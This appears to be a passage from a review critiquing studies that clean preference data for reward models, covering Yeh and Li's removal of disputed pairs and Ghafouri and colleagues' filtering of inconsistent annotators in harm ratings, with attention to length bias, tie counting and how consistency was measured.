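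These gains may partly reflect a bias that the reward models share. If the committee and the final scorer both give long answers higher scores, removing pairs in which a short answer won will raise the score without making the answers better. An AI judge also compared the trained models' answers, and its verdicts agreed well with people's on 50 examples. But the published figure counts ties as successes, so a rate above 50 per cent does not show that the cleaned data won more often than it lost.

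Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs works best, but the evidence is uneven. With one of the methods for which they varied the amount removed, the average score on UltraFeedback was lower than with the uncleaned data at every level from 10 to 40 per cent. They also note that nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the experiment cannot show how many of the removed pairs were errors.

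### Removing inconsistent annotators

Excluding annotators instead of pairs can change the verdicts. In the PluriHarms data on harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. When simulated panels of five were drawn only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed on 17 requests, compared with 11 for panels drawn only from the less consistent half.

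Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators make the combined judgment too permissive. If so, removing them corrects an error. Random answers could have this effect because they average about 50 on this scale. When most people consider a request very harmful, someone who answers at random will usually rate it lower.

But the study measured consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeats of the same request. It compared the variation in a person's ratings within a theme with the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 scores as more consistent than someone who gives 95 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about how to avoid the risks, although the second person may have read more carefully. Filtering could then favour annotators who judge by topic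 and remove those who pay attention to what the user is asking.

Annotators' age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Filtering by consistency is therefore unlikely to exclude one demographic group on a large scale, but it could still exclude a permissive view held by people in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

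Asking annotators to rate identical requests twice could help show whether filtering removes errors or a viewpoint. If the permissive annotators gave the same ratings both times, removing them would make the reward model stricter by excluding people who disagree.
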